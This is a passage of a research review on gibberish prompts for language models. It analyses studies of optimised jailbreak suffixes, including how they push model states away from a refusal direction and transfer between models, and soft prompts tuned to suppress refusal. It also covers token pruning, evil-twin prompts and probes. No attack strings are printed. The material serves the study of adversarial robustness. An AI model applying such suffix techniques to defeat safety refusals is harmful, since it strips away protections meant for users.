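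$$\text{push} = \mathbf{a}_{\text{request}} \cdot \mathbf{v} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

The last is the sideways shift, the size of the movement at right angles to the refusal direction. Suppose the state has only two numbers, the refusal direction is (1, 0), and a suffix moves the state from (6, 2) to (2, 5). The push is then 4 and the sideways shift is 3.

The researchers tested 10,000 suffixes on each of four models from 2023 and 2024. They mostly analyzed whether a suffix made for one request works with other requests on the same model. The table shows how many times greater the odds of success are when a measurement rises by one standard deviation. The figures come from the study's published coefficients, with each measurement considered separately.

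| Measurement | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push away from refusal | 13 | 18 | 35 | 3.6 |
| Sideways shift | 4.2 | 1.1 | 13 | 2.9 |
| Request's alignment with refusal | no clear effect | 0.2 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Similarity in meaning to the original request | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Multiplying the odds by 13 would raise a 1% chance of success to about 12%. The push is clearly the best predictor, while similarity between the requests hardly matters, as one would expect if suffixes act on refusal rather than content.

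When the researchers analysed the first three measurements together, the push still mattered on every model, but a larger sideways shift was now associated with less success on Vicuna and Llama 2. Requests that pointed more strongly towards refusal were now clearly harder to unlock on every model except Llama 3.2. Together, the three measurements and their interactions explained 50% to 69% of the variation on the other three models and 19% on Llama 3.2.

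How far a suffix pushes the model's state away from refusal is measured just before the model starts to reply. This is nearly a measurement of the outcome, so it is less informative as a predictor than it seems. It helps explain how successful suffixes work, but not why a string found on one model should produce the same kind of push on another.

### From Llama 3.2 to Qwen and back

Ball and colleagues tested suffix transfer between only one pair of models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. They describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned of the two, which might suggest that searching on a more aligned model produces stronger suffixes.

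But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to break with its own suffixes, and Llama 3.2 was the hardest. The asymmetry may therefore reflect differences between the targets more than differences between the suffixes. As with task prompts, the fair comparison is between transferred suffixes and the target's own, but the paper gives no figures for it.

Among transferred suffixes, the predictors worked only for those moved from Llama 3.2 to Qwen. For these, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 4 in the joint analysis, compared with 21 for suffixes found on Qwen. For suffixes moved from Qwen to Llama 3.2, no measurement had a statistically significant effect, probably because there were too few successes to analyse.

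### Correlation and cause

All of these results are correlations. Ball and colleagues also ran two kinds of experiment to test whether changing the measured quantities changes the outcome, and found small effects in both.

In one experiment, they had a model rephrase the harmful requests and compared the change in each request's alignment with refusal to the change in its success rate. The correlations were weak but in the expected direction, −0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2, so changes in alignment account for less than 1% and about 3% of the variation in success-rate changes. Rephrasing also changes other things about a request, so even this small effect may not come from its alignment with refusal.

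In the other experiment, they altered the search on Llama 3.2 to favour a larger push or a larger sideways shift. Favouring the push raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% at best, and favouring the sideways shift raised it from 1.5% to 2.7%. Favouring either too strongly produced worse suffixes than the unaltered search. This is causal evidence that the altered search helps, although picking the best of six settings exaggerates the benefit. They report no results for suffixes moved between models in either experiment, so the study doesn't show what causes that kind of transfer.

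In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) took a vector from a model's internal states under one type of attack and used it to weaken other types of attack with quite different wording. This suggests that different attacks can work through the same internal process, which supports the idea of a common refusal mechanism. If separately trained models refuse through similar processes, a suffix could transfer by disrupting those processes, even if the models otherwise handle gibberish quite differently.

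### Do models with similar internals share weaknesses?

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* tested 33 types of attack on the safety training of 20 open models. Most of the attacks weren't optimised suffixes. Attacks transferred better when they were stronger on the source model and when the two models had similar internal states on harmless prompts. Attacks that asked the model to play a character transferred far more often than attacks that put the request in a cipher, so readable language seems to help.

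To make models more alike, the researchers then trained one model in each of three pairs on the other's answers to harmless requests. For example, the similarity between a Qwen2.5 model and a larger Gemma 2 model rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Afterwards, attacks, including optimised suffixes, transferred better from the trained model to the one it had imitated.

The published abstract states that greater similarity "causally increases transfer", which slightly overstates the evidence. The training caused the improvement, but it also taught one model to answer in the other's style, which could by itself help an attack transfer. Similarity also jumped early in training and then levelled off, and transfer didn't closely follow that pattern. The researchers attribute this mismatch to measuring similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

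Gupta and colleagues show that text can in principle transfer between models with quite different internals. For example, one network might turn an input into two internal numbers and output the first, while another stores the same numbers in the opposite order and outputs the second. If an input gives (2, 3) in the first network, it gives (3, 2) in the other, and both output 2. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But subtracting 5 from the first internal number in each network changes the first network's output to −3 and leaves the second network's output at 2.

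Real models have thousands of internal numbers, and the mismatch gets worse as the count grows. If one network's internal space is a random rotation of the other's, the average size of a transferred internal change's effect, relative to its effect on the source, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

where *H* is the count of internal numbers. For 4,096 numbers this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to go in the wrong direction as the right one.

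Gupta and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They tuned soft prompts to suppress refusal, and these almost always failed when moved between independently developed models with vectors of the same length. The soft prompts often worked as well as on the source model when moved between 13 versions of one three-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in their fine-tuning. The internal states of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means identical directions), compared with less than 0.05 for the independent models.

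A revised abstract, titled *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, adds that text enters models through a "shared, discrete tokenizer". This wording is imprecise because tokenizers differ, but the models still receive the same characters. A suffix can therefore transfer if two models respond to text in similar ways, even if their internal states don't match.

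## Which parts of a gibberish prompt do the work?

In a typical gibberish prompt, a few tokens have most of the effect, usually the last token and some words related to the output. People can often recognise these tokens, which may help explain why the prompts transfer, since any model that has learned English could respond to recognisable words. Most of the other tokens matter too, because deleting or swapping one at random usually changes what the model writes. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models released in 2023 and 2024.

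### Deleting tokens

The most detailed study is *Evil twins are not that evil*, which Rakotonirina and colleagues presented at a workshop in November 2025. Each of its strings only has to make Pythia-6.9B write one particular text, so they aren't strictly twins.

Pythia had generated these texts as continuations of Wikipedia passages, choosing the most likely token at each step. The researchers left out continuations that closely resembled the real article, since the model might have memorised them. The search produced 208 ten-token strings, whose continuations averaged about eight tokens.

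Rakotonirina and colleagues tested which tokens each string needed by deleting them one at a time and checking whether the continuation stayed the same. If it did, they kept the shorter string and repeated the process until every further deletion changed the continuation. They could shorten 73% of the strings, and these lost 2.6 tokens on average. In total, they removed about a fifth of the tokens across all 208 strings.

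The string that begins "pulls proper Ryan", which makes Pythia call a film a mess, is a good example. Half of its ten tokens turned out to be unnecessary, including "proper", "SP" and "184". Pythia writes the same sentence after this:

> pulls Ryan critics embry "

The researchers suggest that the unnecessary tokens appear only because the search has to fill ten places. The search usually failed with fewer than ten tokens, and allowing more mostly added useless ones. Digits, punctuation, bits of code and other non-words made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of the remaining ones, so the strings look strange partly because of padding.

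The amount of padding varies between models. The average string lost 2.9 tokens on Pythia-12B, 1.2 on Pythia-1.4B and 0.4 on OLMo-7B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024.

Whether a token is unnecessary can also depend on which tokens have already been deleted. If two tokens do the same job, a string may still work after losing one of them but not both. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem when pruning readable prompts for Llama 3 8B. Deleting tokens in different orders produced shortened prompts whose accuracy varied a lot, and none of the existing methods for scoring a token's importance reliably showed which tokens to delete.

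Many tokens in readable text are unnecessary too. When Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned the original Wikipedia passages in the same way, they removed 24 of 39 tokens on average. One passage ends "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", which Pythia continues with "of which would come from the Treasury." The removable tokens included "the Government for". Longer texts have more room for redundancy, so this result doesn't show that gibberish is more efficient than English.

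### The last token

The last token is the hardest one to change. The researchers could almost never delete it, and nearly every replacement ruined the continuation. The likely reason is that Pythia starts writing immediately after it, so the last token has to lead into the first word. These are the final tokens of three strings, with what Pythia wrote next:

| Last token | Continuation |
|---|---|
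| habitats | for many species of birds and mammals. |
| decides | to sell it to pay off her debts. |
| coincide | with the Garden State Parkway. |

To test this more systematically, the researchers checked how often pairs of neighbouring tokens occur in the Pile, Pythia's training data. Most pairs inside the strings never occur in that data. But the pair formed by a string's last token and the first token of its continuation is typically about as common as a pair in ordinary text. So the end of a gibberish string usually leads into the continuation as normal English would.

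The original Wikipedia passages depend on their last token in the same way, and even more strongly.

### Replacing tokens

Rakotonirina and colleagues next tried replacing each token in the shortened strings with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. On average, 303 replacements per token left the continuation unchanged. The median was only 15, so a minority of tokens must be replaceable by a very large number of others. For about a quarter of the tokens, every replacement changed the continuation.

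The deletion and replacement results suggest three kinds of token:

| Kind | What happens if one deletes it | What can replace it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prunable token | The continuation stays the same | Not tested | "184" in the film string |
| Filler token | The continuation changes | Many unrelated tokens | "tables" in "tables Its 590 chapel wide Rosadian", which can become "app" |
| Keyword token | The continuation changes | A few tokens, usually related ones | "Ireland", which can become "Irish" |

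(The string with "tables" makes Pythia write "marble floor is the largest in the world.")

The line between fillers and keywords is fairly arbitrary. The researchers draw it at 50 substitutes in their examples, or just 0.5% of the tokens they tried. Even for a filler with 300 substitutes, 97% of replacements would fail, so it is replaceable only compared with a keyword.

The substitutes for a keyword are often near synonyms, such as "Iran" for "Tehran", but some are more loosely related, such as "meeting" or "leaving" for "forming". The most common substitutes for fillers are numbers, word pieces and common names such as "Moore", "Brown" and "Smith". The researchers suggest that in some of these cases the model needs a number or a name but not a particular one, which would mean that some fillers carry a little meaning.

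It is less clear why a string would need a filler token that carries no meaning. The filler may keep two other tokens apart, or deleting it may shift the probabilities just enough to change one word of the output. The test counts any such change as a failure, even a small one. In one case, a replacement changed "the American Revolutionary War" to "the Revolutionary War".

Some replacements change the continuation in a way that makes sense. One string contains "Phoenix" and makes Pythia write "making it the largest city in Arizona". If "Toronto" replaces "Phoenix", Pythia writes "Canada" instead of "Arizona". Here the model evidently uses the meaning of a word in the middle of gibberish and combines it with the rest of the string.

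Such neat results are probably not typical, though. The researchers collected all the replacements that changed exactly one word of the continuation, about 3% of the total. The replacement tokens showed a modest tendency to be closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one. This was true in 59% of cases, compared with 48% for the tokens they replaced.

### Can people tell which tokens matter?

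The four researchers also marked each token in the strings by hand as important or unimportant for the continuation. The tokens marked as important had a median of 2 harmless substitutes, and the unimportant ones had a median of 35. (The paper's main text gives 15 instead of 35, but 15 is the median for all tokens, so the 35 in the appendix is almost certainly right.) On a sample of 50 tokens, all four gave the same answer 63% of the time, compared with the 12.5% expected if they had answered by coin toss.

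According to the paper's abstract, experts can "reliably identify" the most influential tokens. But the experts were the paper's authors, who had a theory about which tokens should matter and could see the continuation as they worked. Someone who knows that a string leads to a sentence about the Greek Orthodox Church can easily decide that "Greece" is important. The result shows that people can make sense of a string after seeing its continuation, but not that they could have predicted its effect.

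A harder test would be to show outsiders only the strings and ask them to guess what the model wrote. They would probably do well on some, such as the string about the chapel, and be unable to guess others.

### Why did the twins study find that nearly every token matters?

In the study that introduced twins, Melamed and colleagues tested whether only a few of a prompt's tokens drive a model's output. They replaced each of the first six tokens, one at a time, with an "unknown" symbol, which normally stands for text that a tokenizer can't represent. They then measured the KL distance from the intact prompt to the altered one.

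Replacing tokens usually affected twins more than readable prompts. On Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, swapping almost any token in a twin had some effect. The researchers concluded that twins depend on all their tokens in a way that natural prompts don't. This seems to contradict the finding that many tokens are fillers or can be pruned.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that about 97% of replacements changed the continuation. Someone who tries only one replacement per token will therefore nearly always find that the token matters, even if 300 other replacements would have left the continuation unchanged.

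The choice of symbol could also matter. The smallest Pythia model uses the same token for the unknown symbol and the end of a document, according to tokenizer settings published by EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia. If Melamed and colleagues used that token, everything before it may have looked to the model like part of an earlier document. However, the end-of-document marker was also among the most common harmless substitutes for fillers on Pythia-6.9B, so it doesn't seem unusually destructive, at least in strings that force one continuation.

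The way of measuring damage probably matters more. A continuation changes only when some other token overtakes the likeliest one, while the KL distance registers every shift in probability. Suppose that two possible next words have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and a replacement changes these to 0.51 and 0.49. The model still writes the same word, but the KL distance is

$$0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.51} + 0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.49} \approx 0.016$$

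Now suppose the probabilities start at 0.51 and 0.49 and a replacement swaps them. The model writes a different word, although the KL distance is only 0.0008. So a replacement that is harmless by either measure can be harmful by the other.

The prompts differ as well. A twin has to fit 100 sampled replies, which constrains its tokens more than forcing one short sentence would. The twins study also used complete readable prompts, which can often lose a word without much harm. Rakotonirina and colleagues pruned unneeded tokens from both the gibberish and the readable text before replacing anything, and the two then responded to replacements in much the same way.

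### Removal scores

In their 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues deleted tokens instead of replacing them. A token's removal score is the KL distance from the whole prompt to the prompt without that token:

$$s_i = d_{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{-i})$$

They calculated these scores for twins on 17 small open models and on a model they had trained on simple children's stories. The stories model's vocabulary consists of whole words, so its twins contain no word fragments. The table gives the three highest scores for two readable prompts and their twins.

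| Model | Prompt | Highest removal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Stories model | Tom was nice and they played together in the grass. | Full stop (14.80), "Tom" (7.65), "played" (2.13) |
| Stories model | Twin, beginning "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" | Full stop (16.23), "Bee" (2.75), "dancers" (0.74) |
| Pythia-1.4B | Construct a web address for a book recommendation website. | Full stop (4.00), "Construct" (2.04), "book" (1.74) |
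| Pythia-1.4B | Twin, beginning "onas books auored A gateway URL" | Closing punctuation (3.68), "URL" (2.65), a colon and asterisks (0.77) |

One token usually has far more influence than any other, both in readable prompts and in their gibberish twins. That token is most often a punctuation mark in base models and a noun in chat models.

The last-token effect would explain this difference. A base model starts writing directly after the prompt, so without the full stop it may continue the same sentence. With a chat model, fixed text marking the end of the user's turn normally comes between the prompt and the reply, so the prompt's last token has less effect on how the reply begins. Words that identify the topic are then more important.

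A word that looks important may not be among the most influential. The twin of the sentence about Tom also contains "Tom", as its eleventh token, but its three most influential tokens include "Bee" and "dancers" and not "Tom".

Melamed and colleagues write that these results agree with earlier evidence that gibberish prompts consist largely of fillers with little influence. But Rakotonirina and colleagues use "filler" to mean a token that a string needs. A token with a removal score near zero is closer to what they call prunable, and only about a fifth of the tokens in their strings were prunable.

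The removal scores also seem to conflict with the group's earlier conclusion that twins depend on all their tokens, but both can be true if most tokens have a small but nonzero effect. Deleting a token also differs from replacing it with an unknown symbol, which adds something that doesn't belong there.

### Do rare tokens have special power?

The 2025 study found that, compared with readable prompts, twins contain many more tokens that seldom occur in the training text of Pythia-1.4B and the stories model.

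Twins also use the vocabulary more evenly than readable prompts do. Normalised entropy measures this evenness: it is 1 if a set of prompts uses every token equally often and approaches 0 if it uses one token nearly all the time. It was 0.93 for Pythia's twins and 0.80 for the readable prompts. For the stories model, the figures were 0.90 and 0.71. Ordinary English scores lower because it often repeats words such as "the".

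Melamed and colleagues suggest that models have had too little training on rare tokens to handle them normally, which may make the search more likely to pick them. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare and the search doesn't favor common ones, so it would pick many rare tokens even if they had no unusual effect on the model. Comparing twins with random strings of tokens would help to separate the two explanations, as would checking whether rare tokens have high removal scores.

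The pruned-vocabulary search on Vicuna, which lost nothing by leaving out exotic tokens, also points towards the simpler explanation.

### How easily do the strings break?

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, made 20-token strings that force Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna to write a given sentence. Their targets included opening sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines and lines from business emails. They then damaged the successful strings at random. (The results below also include strings for a set of toxic sentences, because the study doesn't separate them.)

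Deleting or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the strings fail, and changing two or more made over 90% fail. Moving tokens caused slightly fewer failures, but more than 95% of the strings failed with four tokens out of place.

This result is compatible with the finding that 73% of Pythia's strings can lose a token, because Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for a token that the string could spare, while Cherepanova and Zou deleted one at random. If about a fifth of the tokens are prunable, a random deletion should break roughly four strings in five, which fits the result well.

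Removing all the punctuation broke 97% of the strings, but that doesn't show that punctuation is especially important. Many of the strings contain many brackets, slashes and quotation marks, and removing any two tokens usually breaks a string. A fair comparison would remove an equal number of words.

Cherepanova and Zou also checked whether the strings contain the words the model is supposed to write. On average, only about 2 of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, and strings with more of these tokens weren't significantly more likely to work.

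But counting identical tokens misses many obvious clues. For example, the string for the target headline "Manchester Airport building remains closed after crack appeared in wall at gate" includes "Airport building", "remain", "Liverpool Gazette", "crack" and "Wall At Gate". "Wall" and "remain" don't count as matches because they are different tokens from "wall" and "remains".

Other clues indicate the text's source rather than its subject. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contain "wiki" or "ipedia", although neither appears in the targets, and strings for headlines sometimes contain "news" or "title". These clues probably help by making the model more likely to start its output in the style of the source, such as an encyclopedia entry. They are easy to understand and could plausibly work on any model trained on Wikipedia.

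### Does the order of the tokens matter?

If a gibberish prompt were only a collection of keywords, shuffling it should have little effect. In their original study of twins, Melamed and colleagues shuffled both the twins and the readable prompts and measured how far each moved from its unshuffled version. The table shows how often shuffling affected the readable prompt more.

| Model | Start of the search | Readable prompt more sensitive to order |
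|---|---|---|
| Pythia, seven sizes | Cold | 100% |
| Phi-2 | Warm | 97% |
| Gemma 2B | Warm | 84% |
| Gemma 2B | Cold | 63% |
| Vicuna-7B | Cold | 52% |
| Vicuna-7B | Warm | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | Warm | 25% |

Twins are less sensitive to order than readable prompts on Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma, and more sensitive on Mistral. The researchers found no significant difference on Vicuna, but the 95% confidence interval for its warm-start twins runs from 29% to 48%, so these are probably a little more sensitive than the readable prompts.

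The reason the model families differ is unclear. Warm-start twins often keep whole phrases from GPT-4's guess, which shuffling would break up. This could explain why they were more sensitive to shuffling on Vicuna, but on Gemma the cold-start twins were more sensitive.

The 100% figure for Pythia may simply reflect how poorly its twins matched the original sentences. If a string has little influence on what the model writes, shuffling it can't have much effect.

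Rakotonirina and colleagues found that order matters a great deal when Pythia has to produce an exact continuation. They scored the overlap between the old and new continuations from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical. After a full shuffle, the average was 0.03 for gibberish and 0.02 for the pruned Wikipedia passages. Keeping the last token in place raised these scores to 0.06 and 0.03. The differences are statistically significant, but the continuation is ruined in every case. (AutoPrompt's fact-retrieval prompts also lose most of their accuracy after shuffling.)

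This surprised the researchers, who had expected the tokens before the last one to work in almost any order. They suggest that a string contains short sequences that have to stay together, such as two pieces of one word. As evidence, they looked at neighbouring pairs of tokens that occur in the Pile in at least one order. About 60% of these pairs were in their more common order, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so the strings have some natural word order, but not much.

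### How much depends on the original words?

Duan and colleagues, whose strings contain garbled versions of a text, also deleted tokens one at a time. They measured how far each deletion moved the internal state from which Llama 3 8B predicts its next token. In the garbled mathematics problems, deleting words from the original problem usually had more effect than deleting tokens the search added. The researchers concluded that models pick out the keywords and filter out the noise.

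Llama 3 8B solved far more of the problems with the optimised strings than with the original words in random order. The search's changes must therefore help a good deal in combination, even if most of the added tokens have little effect individually, so "noise" is too strong a word for the rest of the prompt. Deleting one token at a time can't reveal this combined effect, because the remaining tokens may make up for the loss.

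Still, the strings performed much worse when the search couldn't use the original words, so those words seem hard to do without. Duan and colleagues think a better search method might narrow the gap.

Searches for twins have no such restriction. Even from a cold start, they can find relevant words and word fragments, such as "formed" and "stronom" in the twin about star formation.

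## Does the model process the gibberish as it does the readable prompt?

Gibberish and English prompts produce measurably different internal states in a model, even when the replies are much the same. It is less clear whether those differences explain why the gibberish works. The model might recover a readable meaning early and then process it as it would the English prompt, or it might reach the same reply in some other way. The three main studies used open models released between 2022 and 2024.

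### Layers, activations and probes

A language model processes text in a series of layers. It keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds something to that vector:

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{attention} + \text{feed-forward}$$

Here *h*<sup>(ℓ)</sup> is a token's vector after layer ℓ. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, weighting some more than others. The feed-forward part then processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

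Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether they contain certain information, such as whether the prompt was gibberish.

### Attention and neurons in two OPT models

Kervadec and colleagues compared handwritten fact-retrieval prompts with five-token gibberish from AutoPrompt and with soft prompts. They used two OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They kept only the kinds of fact for which every type of prompt worked at least occasionally, which left 21 kinds for the smaller model and 24 for the larger.

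They measured how concentrated the attention was by calculating the share of tokens needed to account for 90% of it. They also measured the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is lower when the model is more confident.

| | Smaller model: handwritten | Smaller model: gibberish | Larger model: handwritten | Larger model: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that receive 90% of attention | 34.4% | 30.0% | 30.8% | 28.7% |
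| Entropy of the output | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 3.9 |

The difference in attention is small, and in the larger model it is tiny compared with the variation among handwritten prompts, most of which fell between 17% and 86%. The greater confidence is unsurprising because AutoPrompt searches for prompts that make the right answer likely.

The researchers found a clearer difference in what they call knowledge neurons, which are units inside the feed-forward parts that earlier work had linked to stored facts. They counted a neuron as active for a prompt if it had a positive value for more than 20% of the subjects they inserted into that prompt. The overlap between two prompts is then

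$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{neurons active for both prompts}}{\text{neurons active for at least one}}$$

If two prompts each activate 100 neurons and have 40 in common, the overlap is 40 of 160 distinct neurons, or 25%. Prompts of the same type overlapped by 33% to 66% on average, and prompts of different types by 13% to 26%. Kervadec and colleagues concluded that the models have a distinct pathway for unnatural language.

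Much of this difference may come from the words in the prompts. Two handwritten prompts for the same fact are usually close paraphrases, and among the gibberish prompts, input similarity correlated with neuron overlap at 0.85 and 0.89 on the two models. The gibberish prompts also aren't twins of the handwritten ones, since they got more answers right. A model that gives different answers must differ internally somewhere.

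Another of their results is better evidence for separate pathways. Among pairs of prompts of the same type, those that shared more neurons also tended to get the same answers, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.66. For pairs of one handwritten and one gibberish prompt, the correlation was 0.01 on the smaller model and 0.13 on the larger. So a model can evidently give the same answer to both while using largely different neurons. However, the mixed pairs all overlapped so little that there may have been too little variation to show a correlation.

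Kervadec and colleagues also looked for neurons that influenced the output and were often active for one type of prompt but rarely for the others. They listed the tokens in Wikipedia that activated these neurons most. In the smaller model, the neurons typical of handwritten prompts responded to words such as "why" and "really", while those typical of gibberish responded to many programming terms, such as "iterator" and "filename". They suggest that only natural prompts use a "genuinely linguistic circuit".

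Only four neurons per model met the criteria for gibberish, which is limited evidence for that conclusion, although looser criteria gave similar results. The selection also excluded every neuron that both types of prompt activate heavily, so it can't show that gibberish bypasses the usual processing of language. In the larger model, the neurons typical of gibberish responded to more ordinary words.

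The model learns this pathway, whatever it is, during training. When the researchers ran AutoPrompt on three untrained copies of the larger model, the resulting prompts produced almost no correct answers.

### Can a probe recognise a twin?

Twins allow a fairer comparison, because they get roughly the same replies as their originals. In their 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues trained probes to tell twins from natural prompts at each layer of their small open models. They took the last token's vector and ranked its numbers by how much the average differed between the two kinds of prompt:

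$$\Delta_j = \text{mean}(h_j \text{ for natural prompts}) - \text{mean}(h_j \text{ for twins})$$

A probe that used only the top-ranked numbers could separate twins from natural prompts with high accuracy. Kervadec and colleagues had found something similar on OPT. Their probes worked well at every layer with over 99% of the weights at zero, even on kinds of fact they had not been trained on.

As a check, Melamed and colleagues trained probes to separate one set of natural prompts from another, and these did little better than chance. Probes trained to separate natural prompts from randomly generated ones also did little better than chance, which is surprising because random tokens should be at least as easy to tell from English as twins are. If this result is right, optimisation gives twins some property that random strings lack. But the paper says little about how the researchers made the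 random prompts and doesn't discuss this unexpected result, so it would be rash to rely on it.

The probes may partly detect unusual endings. In a base model's early layers, the last token's vector mostly reflects which token it is. Natural prompts often end with a full stop, while two of the twins the paper prints for Pythia end with "?)." and "$),". A probe could separate many pairs by the last token alone.

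### Why being detectable isn't the same as being the cause

If every twin ended with a bracket, a probe that detected brackets would identify twins perfectly, even if removing the bracket had no effect on any reply. To find out whether an activation affects the output, researchers have to change it and see what happens.

Melamed and colleagues did this by setting the top-ranked numbers to zero at one layer at a time, then checked how much the model's ten most likely next tokens changed. They changed more than when randomly chosen numbers were zeroed, but in most layers the effect was about the same for twins and natural prompts. The researchers had expected a larger effect on twins, because twins are often more sensitive to changes in their tokens. According to George Washington University's summary of the work, there is "no causally distinct subspace", meaning no separate set of activations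 that only twins depend on.

This conclusion may be correct, but the test could easily have missed such a set. Ranking by the raw difference favours numbers that are large for every prompt. For example, a number that averages 50 for natural prompts and 45 for twins ranks above one that averages 0 for natural prompts and 1 for twins. Zeroing the first would probably disrupt any prompt, while the second could be the one that only twins use. A more informative test would give each number in the twin's vector the value it has for the original prompt. If the reply stayed the same, the difference between the values didn't matter.

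Research on spelling mistakes has produced a similar result. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) had models name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They identified the 0.5% of neurons whose activity rose most when the definition contained a typing error, then set that activity to zero. The table shows the accuracy of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on definitions it could answer when they had no errors.

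| | Clean definitions | Definitions with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 100% | 86% |
| Random neurons set to zero | 98% | 87% |
| "Typo neurons" set to zero | 84% | 73% |

The neurons that responded most to errors were at least as important for clean text. So a neuron can be a good indicator of abnormal input and also help process normal text.

Tsuji and colleagues also split correctly spelled words into unusual tokens, such as "y" and "oung", to separate the effect of a misspelling from that of unfamiliar tokens. The same control would be valuable for gibberish. Twins are full of word fragments, so they may be detectable partly because of how the tokenizer splits them.

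The same problem affects attempts to find reasoning inside models. Researchers often look for components of the activations that are more active on text containing reasoning than on other text, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that recurring wording explains many of these components better than reasoning does.

### Comparing the two prompts layer by layer

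Melamed and colleagues also compared how the model's prediction develops across layers for a twin and for its original. A model normally converts only the last layer's vector into next-token probabilities. The researchers applied the same conversion at every layer and calculated the KL distance between the two prompts' probabilities there.

In chat models, the pairs started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. In base models, they tended to differ more from the start but also converged late. The results in the early and late layers both have simpler explanations, although the pattern looks like evidence that the model processes a twin differently from the original before the two converge near the end.

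The late convergence largely results from how the researchers chose the twins. They searched for prompts with similar outputs and discarded the poor matches, and at the last layer the converted vector is the model's actual output. The curve therefore had to fall by that layer, though it could have fallen more gradually.

The early similarity in chat models may come from the fixed text that normally follows the user's prompt, which would make both inputs end with the same token. That token's vector starts out identical for both inputs and can differ only after attention brings in information from the prompts. Base models get no such text, which would explain why their pairs differ sooner.

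The middle of the curve is the hardest part to interpret. The model learned its final conversion for the last layer's vectors, so the conversion may not suit earlier ones. According to earlier research that Tsuji and colleagues summarise, the first layers combine word pieces into words, the next ones add context, and only later layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token. Converting an early vector therefore gives probabilities that may not represent anything the model is about to write.

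The KL distance also depends on how confident the converted predictions are. Imagine that there are only two possible next tokens, and that the twin and the original favour opposite ones. If each prompt gives its favourite a probability of 0.6, the distance is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 0.08$$

When two predictions have different top tokens, the distance between them grows as the probabilities of those tokens rise, even if the tokens stay the same. It reaches 4.5 when each prediction gives its top token a probability of 0.99 and the other token 0.01. A rise in distance in the middle layers could therefore mean that the predictions are becoming more definite, without the model processing the two prompts any more differently.

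The paper doesn't report a comparison with readable paraphrases. "Describe the star formation process." and "What is the star formation process?" might also diverge in the middle layers and converge at the end. If so, the curve would show nothing peculiar to gibberish.

### Does a question help the model recover the meaning?

Duan and colleagues looked for signs that a model reconstructs garbled text. They gave the model a garbled passage followed by a readable question, then compared its internal states with those for the natural passage followed by the same question. The states became more alike as the model processed more of the question, and changed sharply at the words most relevant to the question. They concluded that the question helps the model work out how the keywords relate to each other.

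They show three examples of this effect, which could have a simpler cause. The models in the study process text from left to right, so a later question can't alter the vectors that the model has already computed for the passage. Any growth in similarity must come from the vectors of the question's tokens, and the question is identical in both versions. Two passages about different subjects might also produce increasingly similar states if the same question followed them. The sharp change at relevant words suggests that something more is happening, but it is hard to tell without an unrelated passage for comparison.

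Duan and colleagues also converted some intermediate vectors into tokens. In one problem, Brandon sold 86 geckos last year and twice as many the year before. With the noise removed, the garbled version reads "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He". The converted tokens begin "brandon He sold he 86 sold twice", which puts the seller before the verb. But they continue "sold twice sold last twice year sold", which doesn't make clear when Brandon sold the 86.

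The other fragment is weaker evidence. The garbled text is "a monthly $500 salary Ruiz receives", and the converted tokens keep nearly the same order, with "a" inserted between many of the words. They end with "receives a salary", which is correct, but a model might predict "a salary" after "receives" without understanding the passage.

Finally, the researchers trained a probe on ordinary English to recover a sentence's grammatical structure from Llama 3 8B's activations, then applied it to the garbled sentence about EcoGardens. Part of the resulting tree sensibly connects the company, the initiative and the sustainable packaging. But this kind of probe produces a tree for any string, and the researchers picked out the part that made sense.

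Models can translate the strings back into English, which is better evidence that they can reconstruct the meaning, although the search selected the strings for this purpose. It also doesn't show that a model reconstructs the passage when it only has to answer a question about it.

### One route or two?

Two explanations are still possible. A model might pick out the meaningful tokens in a gibberish prompt, largely ignore the rest, and then process the request as it would in English. Or the gibberish might lead to the same reply through different internal steps, with the processing of the two prompts becoming similar only near the output.

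If the first account is right, a twin's middle-layer state should be closer to its original's than to an unrelated request's. None of the three studies reports this test for twins. Kervadec and colleagues' results favour separate routes, but their prompts differed in output as well as wording. Duan and colleagues' results favour reconstruction, but their strings contain most of the original words.

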